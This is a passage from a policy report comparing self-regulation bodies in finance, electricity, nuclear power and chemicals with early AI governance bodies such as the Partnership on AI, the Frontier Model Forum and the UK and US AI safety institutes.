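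FS-ISAC sends members alerts that describe a threat, rate its severity and recommend a fix. A bank that reports a break-in may face embarrassment, lawsuits and questions from its regulator. The centre therefore promises not to attribute information to a member, or disclose that a firm is a member, without permission.

Members also need to control how far a warning spreads. FS-ISAC uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a color code common in cybersecurity. Recipients may not pass on red information, but they may share amber with colleagues and clients who need it, green with the wider security community, and clear with anyone. Without such labels, a cautious firm would have to choose between telling thousands of companies and telling nobody. The system still depends on recipients following the labels.

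FS-ISAC now admits banks, credit unions, insurers, payment companies, financial technology firms and some of their suppliers. It sets fees by tier, based on a firm's industry and its assets, revenue or funds under management (FS-ISAC, 2025), so a small credit union can join for less than a global bank pays. Higher tiers also include more services, such as a confidential monthly meeting of security chiefs open only to the top four tiers.

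FS-ISAC's *What we do* lists about 5,000 member firms in 75 countries, with $100 trillion in assets. FS-ISAC also reports that its cooperation with the US Treasury expanded and that attendance at their monthly unclassified briefings rose from 200 to 2,000.

These numbers count the firms that receive warnings, which may be far more than the firms that send them. A firm that pays its fee can read every alert and contribute none, and anonymity makes this harder for other members to notice. Some free riding may be worth tolerating, because small firms often lack analysts who could write a useful alert, and protecting them denies criminals an easy target. The larger risk is that the few firms doing most of the reporting will hold back sensitive details as the audience grows.

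### Why British banks and police began meeting

FATF's recommendations require banks to report transactions they suspect of involving the proceeds of crime. In *The Role of Financial Information-Sharing Partnerships in the Disruption of Crime*, a study for the British security think tank RUSI, Maxwell and Artingstall expected firms in the UK and the US to file over 2.6 million such reports in 2017. They concluded that 80 to 90% of reports were of no use to active investigations.

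That figure is an estimate from interviews with the heads of national financial intelligence units, which receive the reports. It also excludes later uses. Spotlight on Corruption (2026), a British campaign group, points out that a report may become valuable years afterwards, when police are piecing together a suspect's finances. The interviews still identified a real weakness. Banks seldom knew whom the police were investigating or which reports had helped, so many reported anything unusual to protect themselves.

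JMLIT started in 2015 as an attempt to give banks better direction. The National Crime Agency (NCA), the Home Office, the City of London Police and the banking industry designed it together, and it began with 12 partners. An early presentation, *Multi Agency Collaboration*, describes a weekly meeting at the NCA's London headquarters with vetted staff from 13 banks. Police briefed them on a suspected laundering case, and the banks could then check their records at the same time. Criminals often split money between several banks so that no single bank sees the whole pattern, and these meetings let investigators combine the banks' information.

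The taskforce also involved firms outside its core group. More banks joined expert groups on subjects such as human trafficking and terrorist financing, and every member of the bankers' trade association could receive alerts without confidential details. These tiers limited who saw the most sensitive information, whereas FS-ISAC's depend mainly on a firm's size and what it pays. JMLIT could therefore reach many firms while only a small group discussed named suspects.

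The pilot ended in April 2016 and JMLIT continued as a regular operation. In 2018 it became part of the new National Economic Crime Centre inside the National Crime Agency (NCA). By July 2025 it had more than 200 partners, including telecoms and technology companies, and its work extended to fraud, sanctions evasion and sexual exploitation, according to the NCA's *10 Year Anniversary of the UK's Public Private Partnerships*.

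### The law that let banks talk

British banks owe their customers confidentiality, but in the 1923 case *Tournier* the court recognised four exceptions: a legal requirement, a duty to the public, the bank's own legitimate interests, and the customer's consent. A bank that relied on public duty had to be ready to prove in court that the duty applied. Data protection law added the risk of fines and claims for damages.

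JMLIT could start quickly because Parliament had already created a legal gateway, a provision that lets people disclose information they would otherwise have to keep secret. Section 7 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 lets anyone share information with the NCA to help it do its job. FATF called this "a strong feature of the system", according to evidence to the UK Parliament.

The gateway did not cover banks that wanted to share information with each other without the NCA. According to the Home Office's *Criminal Finances Act* (2017), the government's assessment of the new law, banks said they would not share customer data with one another unless Parliament protected them from lawsuits. The 2017 Act gave them that protection if they suspected money laundering, unless they acted negligently or maliciously. Firms had to keep records of what they shared and report any resulting suspicion to the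 NCA. The government originally allowed 28 days for an exchange but extended this to 84 after firms objected. A 2023 act extended sharing among firms covered by the money-laundering rules, and those provisions took effect in January 2024 (McIntyre, *ECCTA guidance on anti-money laundering information sharing*).

Sharing remained voluntary under the 2017 Act, with no penalty for refusing a request, so a bank could benefit from its competitors' records while offering little of its own. The Home Office assumed that firms would take part because they would gain more than they spent, but it had tried and failed to get estimates of the cost. Thirteen banks that meet every week can probably see who never helps, which puts pressure on each of them to share, but that pressure is much weaker among 200 partners.

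Unless a court orders otherwise, customers have no right to learn that banks have exchanged information about them under the Act, so they cannot correct mistakes. The government's reason is that warning customers would help real launderers escape.

A more basic objection is that informal exchanges of this kind lack a lawful basis under EU data protection rules. U4's *Public-private partnerships for financial information sharing*, an October 2025 review by an anti-corruption research centre, cites the legal scholars Brewczyńska and Kosta for this conclusion. Kosta and other colleagues, however, found a Dutch partnership lawful because the country's financial intelligence unit runs it and already has the necessary powers. A clear statute or a public body in charge can settle whether sharing is legal, but not whether so many people's records need to be shared.

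### What the counts of accounts and arrests prove

JMLIT publishes running totals of its results. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, gives the totals as of June 2020 in *Information fusion in the fight against financial crime*, and U4 reproduces the official figures to the end of 2024.

| | June 2020 (UK Finance) | End of 2024 (U4) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts closed | 3,400 | 8,100 | 4,700 |
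| Arrests | 210 | 391 | 181 |
| Assets seized, restrained or frozen | £56 million | £248 million | £192 million |

Arrests ran at about 40 a year in both periods, although membership and the range of crimes had grown. The value of assets rose about four times as fast in the second period, but much of that increase may come from a single case. In 2022 the taskforce helped the Ministry of Defence Police find 45 accounts linked to a suspected fraud over a defence contract, and investigators froze £53 million, which is more than a quarter of the increase if the total includes it.

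The partnership does produce usable leads, and by the end of 2024 it had identified more than 10,700 accounts previously unknown to law enforcement. The totals do not show how many arrests or seizures police would have made anyway, using court orders and ordinary reports, and not every arrest leads to a conviction. U4 found that most partnerships do not explain how they attribute results to shared information, and that most assessments are internal.

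The scale is also modest. Spotlight on Corruption reports that ordinary suspicious activity reports in which firms sought consent for a transaction helped deny suspected criminals over £382 million in 2024/25. That is more than JMLIT reported for its whole first decade, though the measure is broader than JMLIT's and some money may appear in both totals. Maxwell's later RUSI study, *Expanding the Capability of Financial Information-Sharing Partnerships*, also judged that such partnerships played a small part in fighting financial crime, but credited them with better and faster reports and with making agencies more willing to share.

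The count of closed accounts is the hardest to interpret as a success. JMLIT reported about 20 closures for every arrest. Some suspects hold several accounts, and closing one may stop a fraud in progress, but a bank can also drop a customer on suspicion alone. A launderer may then open an account elsewhere, and an innocent customer may struggle to find another bank. The legal scholar Vogel, whom U4 cites, warns that a customer who loses an account because of information from a partnership may be able to hold the state responsible. Closing an account too early can also alert a suspect, so police sometimes ask a bank to keep it open.

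### The limits of a trusted group

Maxwell's later study, which drew on 22 events in 13 jurisdictions, found that partnerships struggled to expand without weakening the trust they depended on. Small groups could share sensitive details and still include the banks that filed most of the reports. But banks did this voluntary work on top of their legal duties and got little credit for it from regulators. Maxwell's main recommendation was therefore that financial supervisors formally recognise the work.

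Small groups leave many firms out. A representative of a financial technology company told researchers that many companies could not join JMLIT because they "were considered too small". Estate agents, accountants and lawyers supplied only about 1% of suspicious activity reports in 2024/25, despite their known role in moving illicit money. Spotlight on Corruption blames this partly on the lack of feedback tailored to these professions. A partnership built around large banks may get better at detecting crime in those banks while criminals use other channels.

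The banks' closeness to government also drew criticism. Euromoney's *JMLIT* reported a debate over "policy capture", in which banks had avoided a new criminal law while the government relied more on voluntary partnership. This resembles the complaint that FINRA is too close to brokers, though JMLIT, unlike FINRA, does not write rules or punish anyone.

In July 2024 the NCA and seven banks chose to share more data within a small group. Their Data Fusion pilot put bank data scientists and investigators in one team to analyse account and transaction records in bulk, instead of asking about one suspect at a time. The NCA reports that the team produced over 300 intelligence products. In one case, its information helped police to arrest four suspects linked to a crime group from the western Balkans. In July 2025 two of them were on bail and two had been released under investigation. The NCA made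 the team permanent that month. Bulk analysis can find suspects no bank or officer had thought to ask about, but it also involves examining the records of many people who are not suspected of anything.

Other countries adopted the British approach quickly. At a London summit in 2016, 21 governments promised to create similar partnerships. Hong Kong started a pilot in 2017 and made it permanent in 2019. Europol's cross-border partnership grew from 28 institutions in 2017 to around 100 members and observers by 2025. FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026) found that only six of the 50 jurisdictions that answered its survey had neither a partnership nor plans for one in the near future. Countries with partnerships may have been more likely to answer, but FATF also found many partnerships in countries that did not. Despite this growth, U4 could not find a comprehensive independent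 study of how well any of these partnerships works.

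## How electricity, nuclear and chemical industry bodies gained or lacked authority, 1965 to 2007

British banks and police started JMLIT without a disaster prompting them, but companies in electricity, nuclear power and chemicals adopted common rules only after a major accident. Those rules varied greatly in force. The electricity industry's body had no legal power for almost 40 years, until Congress made its standards binding. Nuclear operators set up an institute that cannot issue fines but has helped to remove a utility's top executives. The chemical industry let its members grade themselves, and its main safety programme attracted firms that polluted more than their competitors.

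### Voluntary rules for the power grid

On 9 November 1965 a power failure cut off 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. A bill to create a national council on power coordination failed in 1967, but it prompted the utilities to set up their own council, according to *Milestones*, a timeline by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC started in June 1968 as the National Electric Reliability Council, with nine regional organisations under it. It relied on peer pressure and mutual interest to make utilities follow its guides. Utilities shared an interest in reliability because one that lets its lines fail can black out its neighbors within minutes.

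Later failures led to further voluntary measures. After New York City lost power in 1977, Congress allowed the federal government to propose standards that utilities could ignore, but no administration ever proposed any. Two large blackouts in the West in 1996 prompted some utilities there to sign agreements to pay fines if they broke certain rules.

NERC's board declared in 1992 that compliance should be mandatory. In 1997 a government task force and an independent panel formed by NERC reached the same conclusion, partly because competition was spreading through the industry. Careful maintenance benefits everyone on the grid, but a company that pays for it may lose business to one that does not. Both groups recommended a self-regulatory organisation backed by federal law, and Congress passed such a law in 2005.

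### What investigators found in 2003

Shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power, some of them for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) that the grid had been secure an hour earlier. Then three major lines owned by the Ohio utility FirstEnergy failed because the company had let trees grow too close to them. FirstEnergy's monitoring and alarm systems had broken down, so its operators did not realise how quickly conditions were getting worse. The regional coordinator that could have warned them was working from out-of-date data.

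NERC identified seven breaches of its policies. FirstEnergy, for example, did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing a line. But NERC had no specific requirements for trimming trees, so inadequate trimming, one of the main causes of the blackout, broke no clear rule. NERC's audits were irregular, and a company that failed one did not have to fix the problem.

The task force traced these weaknesses to NERC's dependence on the industry. Members drafted the standards and voted on them. NERC's $13 million budget came from dues that utilities and other companies paid to regional councils, which made it hard for NERC to act forcefully against those companies. The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties. The task force claimed only that clear, mandatory rules "might have averted the start of this blackout". But FirstEnergy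 had broken clear rules as well as vague ones, and the threat of a fine would not have fixed its failed alarms.

Energy bills containing the necessary provisions were already before Congress when the task force reported. Congress passed the Energy Policy Act in July 2005, and President Bush signed it on 8 August. A member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate electricity trade, later said that the blackout and the task force's recommendations had "forced us to recognize the need" for enforceable standards (FERC, 2007).

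### How NERC makes and enforces a standard

The 2005 law, now the U.S. Code section *Electric reliability* (2014), required FERC to certify a single organisation to write and enforce standards. The organisation had to be independent of the companies it regulated, while giving them a fair say in choosing its directors. It also had to spread its charges among electricity users, which ended the dependence on members' dues. NERC was the only applicant, according to the task force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006).

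FERC certified NERC in July 2006. In *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), it approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had proposed and ordered significant improvements to 56 of them. The approved standards became enforceable on 18 June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day. They bind every user, owner and operator of the main grid, whether or not they belong to NERC. Congress therefore did not have to require anyone to join a private association, as it had required stockbrokers to do.

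People from the industry still draft the standards. Utilities and other interested groups comment and vote on a draft, and NERC's board then decides whether to send it to FERC. In July 2026, a ballot approved revised rules on how equipment such as solar and wind plants must ride through disturbances on the grid. The vote was 88% in favor, although the New York State Reliability Council voted against (*NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary*, 2026).

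FERC can approve a standard or send it back, but it cannot rewrite one, whereas the SEC can amend FINRA's rules. FERC can also order NERC to propose a standard on a subject NERC has neglected. Congress requires FERC to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, except on a standard's effect on competition, because an industry that writes its own rules may favor established companies.

If NERC or one of its regional bodies suspects a violation, it must notify the company and offer a hearing before it imposes a penalty. The penalty cannot take effect until the 31st day after the case is filed with FERC. The company has 30 days to ask for a review, in which FERC can uphold, change or cancel the penalty. FERC can also penalise a company directly, so leniency by NERC would not necessarily protect its members. Three years after certification and every five years after that, NERC must show that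 it still qualifies, and FERC can begin proceedings to withdraw its status.

FERC recently widened NERC's reach by using its power to order a standard. Data centres can change their electricity demand almost instantly, which destabilises the grid, and NERC had been studying the problem since 2024. On 16 July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to propose binding rules by the end of the year and to register the data centres themselves (POWER, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). Until then, FERC had treated data centres mostly as ordinary customers. The rules passed their final industry ballot by mid-October. They cover computing sites that draw 50 megawatts or more from high-voltage lines (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability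 Requirements*, 2026).

A body with legal authority may still fail to write the right rule in time. Cold weather shut down many Texas power plants in February 2011, and federal and NERC staff recommended that owners protect their equipment against freezing. NERC still had no mandatory standard for this when another freeze left millions of Texans without power in February 2021. More than 200 people died, and FERC approved cold-weather standards that August.

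### Nuclear operators inspect one another

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and staff there had made the same mistake but caught it in time. The operators at Three Mile Island never learned of it.

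In December 1979, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of failures and near misses from the plants and shares the lessons with the other plants. Teams of inspectors, including experienced staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years. They watch how people run and maintain the plant and rate it from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO does not publish its plant ratings, but it reveals them at an annual meeting of the industry's chief executives. The head of a badly run plant must sit among people whose own businesses would suffer if that plant had an accident. A poor rating also costs money, because the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO. A utility may leave INPO, but it would lose its insurance and attract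 the attention of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that can shut a plant down.

INPO needed the Commission's help with the worst cases. It had spent years pressing the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve, with little success. In March 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two most senior executives left within months. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that INPO had twice given the Commission its own assessment of a plant. The Commission then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

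The political scientist Joseph Rees conducted well over 100 interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). He describes the industry's safety practices before Three Mile Island as appalling and credits INPO with much of the improvement afterwards. The title refers to operators' dependence on one another, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Rees argues that this shared vulnerability helped operators develop common standards of conduct, which they enforced largely through peer pressure.

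INPO's share of the improvement is hard to determine because the Commission also tightened its requirements after 1979. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid, damage that neither the Commission's inspectors nor INPO's had caught.

Secrecy makes INPO harder to judge. A public interest group asked the Commission for reports on plant incidents that INPO had supplied voluntarily. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Commission to withhold them, partly because companies might otherwise stop sharing such information. Confidentiality encourages utilities to be frank with one another, but it also keeps people who live near a plant from learning how INPO rated it.

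After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators extended the INPO model to other countries by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, with regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. WANO also sends teams of experienced staff to review plants, and its members include companies from rival political blocs. But no international regulator can close a plant, so WANO depends on its members and their national regulators to act on what it finds. It has a much wider membership than INPO but less power over each operator.

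### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation, because the public made little distinction between companies. In the United States, the share of people with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes have emerged in industries that the public distrusts or regards as inherently unsafe.

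The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that began in the mid-1980s and had versions in 45 countries by 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in October 1989 and required every member to take part. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning.

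The codes specified what firms should work on but not what they should achieve. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so, and one board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was part of the reason, since it limits how far rival companies can agree to punish one another.

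King and Lenox tested whether the Responsible Care programme made its members cleaner. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database to which US factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because members tended to be large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

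King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, because a simple count of pounds released would have been misleading. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. To compare factories that made similar products, they estimated how much a factory of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

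They found that large and well-known firms, and firms that specialised in chemicals, were more likely to take part, but so were firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business. The heavier polluters had the most to gain from appearing responsible, and nothing in the programme kept them out.

In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although that test depended on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. The pace of improvement increased after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the firms outside it.

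King and Lenox acknowledge limits to their study. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. The statistical models explain only a small part of the variation between firms. The study also measures routine pollution, not accidents, although it was an accident that had hurt the industry's reputation.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) found that members' plants released more toxic pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. But their companion study, published the same year, found that members' plants had fewer accidents. Companies pay heavily for accidents at their own plants, so they may have had more reason to follow the safety codes than the pollution codes.

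By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's original codes with a new management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification, as the Duke Chronicle reported in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote that his research with Lenox had helped bring about reform. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he concluded that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check that members comply.

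### What separates the cases

| | NERC before the 2005 law | NERC since 2007 | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How one firm's failure hurts others | Blackouts spread across the grid | Blackouts spread across the grid | The public or the regulator may turn against every plant | The industry's reputation suffers |
| Firms covered | Utilities in the regional councils | All users, owners and operators of the main grid | All US nuclear plant operators | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical firms |
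| Who checks | Regional councils, unevenly | NERC and its regional bodies | INPO's inspectors | The firms themselves |
| Penalties | Almost none | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Peer pressure and higher insurance premiums | Expulsion, never used |
| Regulator behind the body | None with power over its standards | FERC | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None with a role in the programme |

Before 2005, NERC's members shared a physical risk and knew one another well, but this was not enough to keep them all operating safely. FirstEnergy neglected the trees near its power lines, and its regional council did not properly review how it ran its system. A utility that cut corners kept all of the savings but shared the danger with its neighbors.

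INPO did better with the same kind of shared risk, but it had other advantages. Rees, whom King and Lenox cite on this point, emphasises that the nuclear industry had few companies and that government regulation limited competition between them. He calls the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Utilities in the 1980s could usually pass the cost of safety on to their customers. Frontier AI developers are also few and know one another, but they compete hard, and no regulator lets them recover the cost of safety.

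These comparisons cannot show which condition matters most, because INPO had all of them and Responsible Care had hardly any. King and Lenox propose that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can see how each firm performs and punish those that cheat. FERC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission fit that description, but an independent certifier might also fill this role. Outsiders need good data, and King and Lenox note that their study would have been almost impossible in an industry with less public reporting.

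Accidents helped create all of these bodies, but how much authority they gained depended on what companies feared and what legislation lawmakers had ready. The blackouts of 1965, 1977 and 1996 produced only voluntary measures. But by 2003, NERC and two expert groups had been calling for mandatory rules for years, and Congress had draft legislation ready to pass. Nuclear operators set up INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island because another accident could have ended their business. Chemical companies worried mainly about their reputation, which, as King and Lenox observe, a trade association can protect by changing what people think of the industry without changing what its factories release.

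## The first AI bodies and their narrow starting terms, 2016 to 2024

Utilities and chemical companies organised after disasters, but AI developers and governments set up their first joint bodies before any comparable accident, mostly because the technology was moving faster than they had expected. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Every one of these bodies depended on companies agreeing to the terms on which they joined, paid or opened their models.

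### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016. Suleyman (2016), writing for Google's subsidiary DeepMind in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, said the non-profit would be a forum for open discussion of the benefits and challenges of AI. Its two tasks in the founding press release, preserved in AmCham Norway's *Industry Leaders Establish Partnership on AI Best Practices*, were to advance public understanding of AI and to recommend best practices on subjects such as fairness, privacy and reliability. The release did not list testing models or collecting reports of failures among its tasks.

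The founders also tried to show that they would not control the partnership. Fortune (2016) reported that each of the five companies would have one seat on a ten-member board, and the companies promised equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members in their press release. They pledged several years of funding but did not disclose the amount, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*.

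The Partnership on AI then expanded quickly, before it had hired an executive director. Apple and six board members from non-profits joined early in 2017, and in May the Partnership announced that 22 more organisations were joining. Eight were companies, including Intel and Sony, and 14 were non-profits, including UNICEF, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. OpenAI was already a partner, and the Partnership counted it as a non-profit.

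By 2020 the Partnership on AI had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*. Companies paid membership dues and foundations gave grants, according to the Partnership's *Frequently Asked Questions*. *Baidu leaves Partnership on AI* reports that Baidu, a Chinese search company that joined in 2018, blamed high fees and its own financial troubles when it withdrew. That left the Partnership without a Chinese member.

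Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in 2020. In its resignation letter, it wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" and that it had not seen the Partnership change the attitude of member companies. It also complained that members disagreed too much to produce anything it could use. Access Now wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, and a body that included the companies selling AI was unlikely to recommend them.

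Some companies later acted on the Partnership's advice. Its ten-year timeline, Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, records that in 2022 Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership's recommendations on the people who label training data. In 2020 the Partnership also launched the AI Incident Database, which has collected more than 1,000 reports of AI failures. These examples come from the Partnership itself, and they are compatible with Access Now's complaint because they show companies adopting guidance that suited them.

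The Partnership's most demanding project involved a much smaller group. In 2023 ten organisations agreed to support a framework for labelling AI-generated images, audio and video. Supporters were also required to write up how they had applied it, and 18 eventually submitted case studies. The Partnership therefore got detailed accounts of firms' practices only from members who volunteered for this second, narrower commitment.

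Today the Partnership has about 140 partners, including OpenAI and South Korea's AI safety institute but not Anthropic, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). It is a charity under US tax law and received 53% of its 2025 revenue from companies. In 2026 it adopted a five-year plan and announced a public tracker of what organisations have done to develop AI responsibly.

### The Frontier Model Forum

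Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a much more selective body, the Frontier Model Forum, on 26 July 2023. The founding announcement (Anthropic, 2023) listed four aims: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with governments and others, and support for useful applications such as early cancer detection. The Forum has since dropped the last aim, narrowing its mandate while its membership grew. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three mandates and says that the work concentrates on severe risks such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

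The Forum's first definition of a frontier model was oddly strict. It covered models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excluded every model already on sale. The Forum now counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model released in December 2026 would have to beat the best models of December 2025, but not those released in autumn 2026. The Forum says it made the definition broad to include more firms that could contribute.

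Capability is only the first test for an applicant. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* also requires a firm to:

- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them
- show that its safety reviews can lead it to delay or suspend a release
- support safety research, including evaluations by third parties
- take part in the Forum's activities and help to fund them for at least three years.

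These conditions are stricter than any the stockbrokers' association could impose in 1939, when the Maloney Act required it to admit nearly everyone without a record of misconduct. The Forum can protect its reputation by turning away a careless developer, but it then has no influence over that developer. Its board has one representative from each member firm, so established developers have a say in which competitors may join.

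Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, bringing its membership to six firms. To join, they had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safety measures in development. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the same six firms as its only members in December 2025.

Unlike the Partnership, the Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations, which serve their members' common interests and may lobby. On the day of the launch, Confino (2023) pointed out in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be the first true AI lobby* that the founders wanted to help craft the rules for their own technology. The Forum says it does not lobby, but it sends comments to US agencies and testified before a House subcommittee in June 2026, according to Frontier Model Forum's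 *Publications*, so it has ways to influence policy that it does not regard as lobbying.

Member fees pay for the Forum, whose operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. A larger sum went through the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum announced in October 2023 along with its first executive director, Chris Meserole. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the initial commitment at over $10 million, from the four companies and donors such as the Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund has since awarded $4 million to 12 recipients and more than $5.2 million to another 11. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions to check whether a model can help solve practical problems in a virus laboratory.

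The Forum, the developers' own association, set up the fund to pay for independent tests of developers' models. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed it at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing down, and the Forum took over the fund. The founders had also promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, but the Forum now describes its governance as an executive director and an operating board of member firms.

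None of the founding terms required a member to let other members or a government test an unreleased model. The Frontier Model Forum's task was to help firms compare methods, starting with a common definition of red-teaming. In March 2025, its members also signed an agreement on sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. Its most recent project, in late 2026, is a scale for rating the danger of "jailbreaks", which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* is open for comment until 21 December 2026.

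### Britain's taskforce becomes an institute

The British government wanted to examine AI models itself, so in 2023 it created the Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Its chairman, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had obtained Covid vaccines quickly by working outside the usual departmental routines.

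Its first mandate combined two purposes. In a statement to the UK Parliament, a minister said the money was to help Britain adopt the next generation of safe AI, while the chairman was mainly interested in researching AI's dangers. On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce to emphasise that research. In its report that day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

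The Taskforce had no legal power to inspect a model, so it relied on companies' promises. Its first progress report stated that companies had already committed to "deep model access" so that Taskforce researchers could evaluate models without constraint. The Taskforce also needed skilled staff, and Hogarth (2023) reported on 30 October that its research team had tripled and that it was working with 11 partner organisations on subjects such as biosecurity and deceptive behavior by models.

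A few days later, at its AI summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Donelan (2023), the technology secretary, called the institute a "more permanent structure" and the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee. According to Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, the institute kept the safety research and evaluations, while the department kept the work of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities.

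This change gave the institute a narrower mandate than the Taskforce and a more secure place in government. But Parliament did not pass an act to create it, and it remained part of the department, so a later minister could redirect it without asking Parliament. This helps explain how easily its name and priorities changed in 2025.

Governments and companies at the summit supported testing models before and after release, according to UKAuthority's *UK government launches AI Safety Institute*. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among the institute's first partners. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had spoken of making Britain the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, but the institute he set up was a testing laboratory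 with no regulatory power.

The institute, now the UK AI Security Institute, still tests leading models. In 2026 it evaluated the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and began a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

### The American institute, its consortium and its testing agreements

The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week as the Bletchley summit. The Commerce Department placed it in NIST, a non-regulatory agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In March 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute, a small fraction of what Britain had given its Taskforce.

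NIST worked with outsiders partly through the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which started on 8 February 2024 with the Frontier Model Forum among its founding members. It grew to more than 280 organisations, including developers, universities, civil society groups and companies that use AI but do not develop it. Each signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner contribute staff, equipment or knowledge to joint work. The government may not pay the partner under such a contract. Members joined working groups on topics such as red-teaming and evaluating dangerous capabilities.

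The research agreement committed members to taking part in this work, but it did not require developers to submit models for testing, report failures or follow the working groups' methods. This made it easy for university departments and small firms to join, because they had no unreleased frontier models to hand over. It also meant that NIST could not learn from the consortium what the next model would be able to do.

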